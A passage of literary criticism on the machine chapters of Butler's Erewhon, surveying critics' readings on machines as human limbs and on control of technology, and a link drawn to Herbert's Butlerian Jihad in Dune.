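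Other critics concentrate on the idea that machines are limbs. Neill, citing Zemka's *Erewhon and the End of Utopian Humanism* (2002), says that such limbs undo the coherence of human nature. This would be awkward for the professor, who needs to know where humans stop and machines start if he is to protect one from the other. The website Critical Posthumanism reads the chapters as a challenge to the assumption that people control their technology. The stokers and colliers in the treatise support that reading, but a person can doubt that anyone controls the railways without being in favour of destroying them.

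Sci Phi Journal connects current fears about artificial intelligence with *Erewhon* through Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). Herbert's Butlerian Jihad, whose name alludes to Butler, was a crusade that people fought long ago against thinking machines. The fear behind it is much like the professor's, but Herbert's rule is far narrower: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The Erewhonians chose which machines to give up by age, so they lost a washerwoman's mangle but would have kept a calculating machine if it had been old enough.
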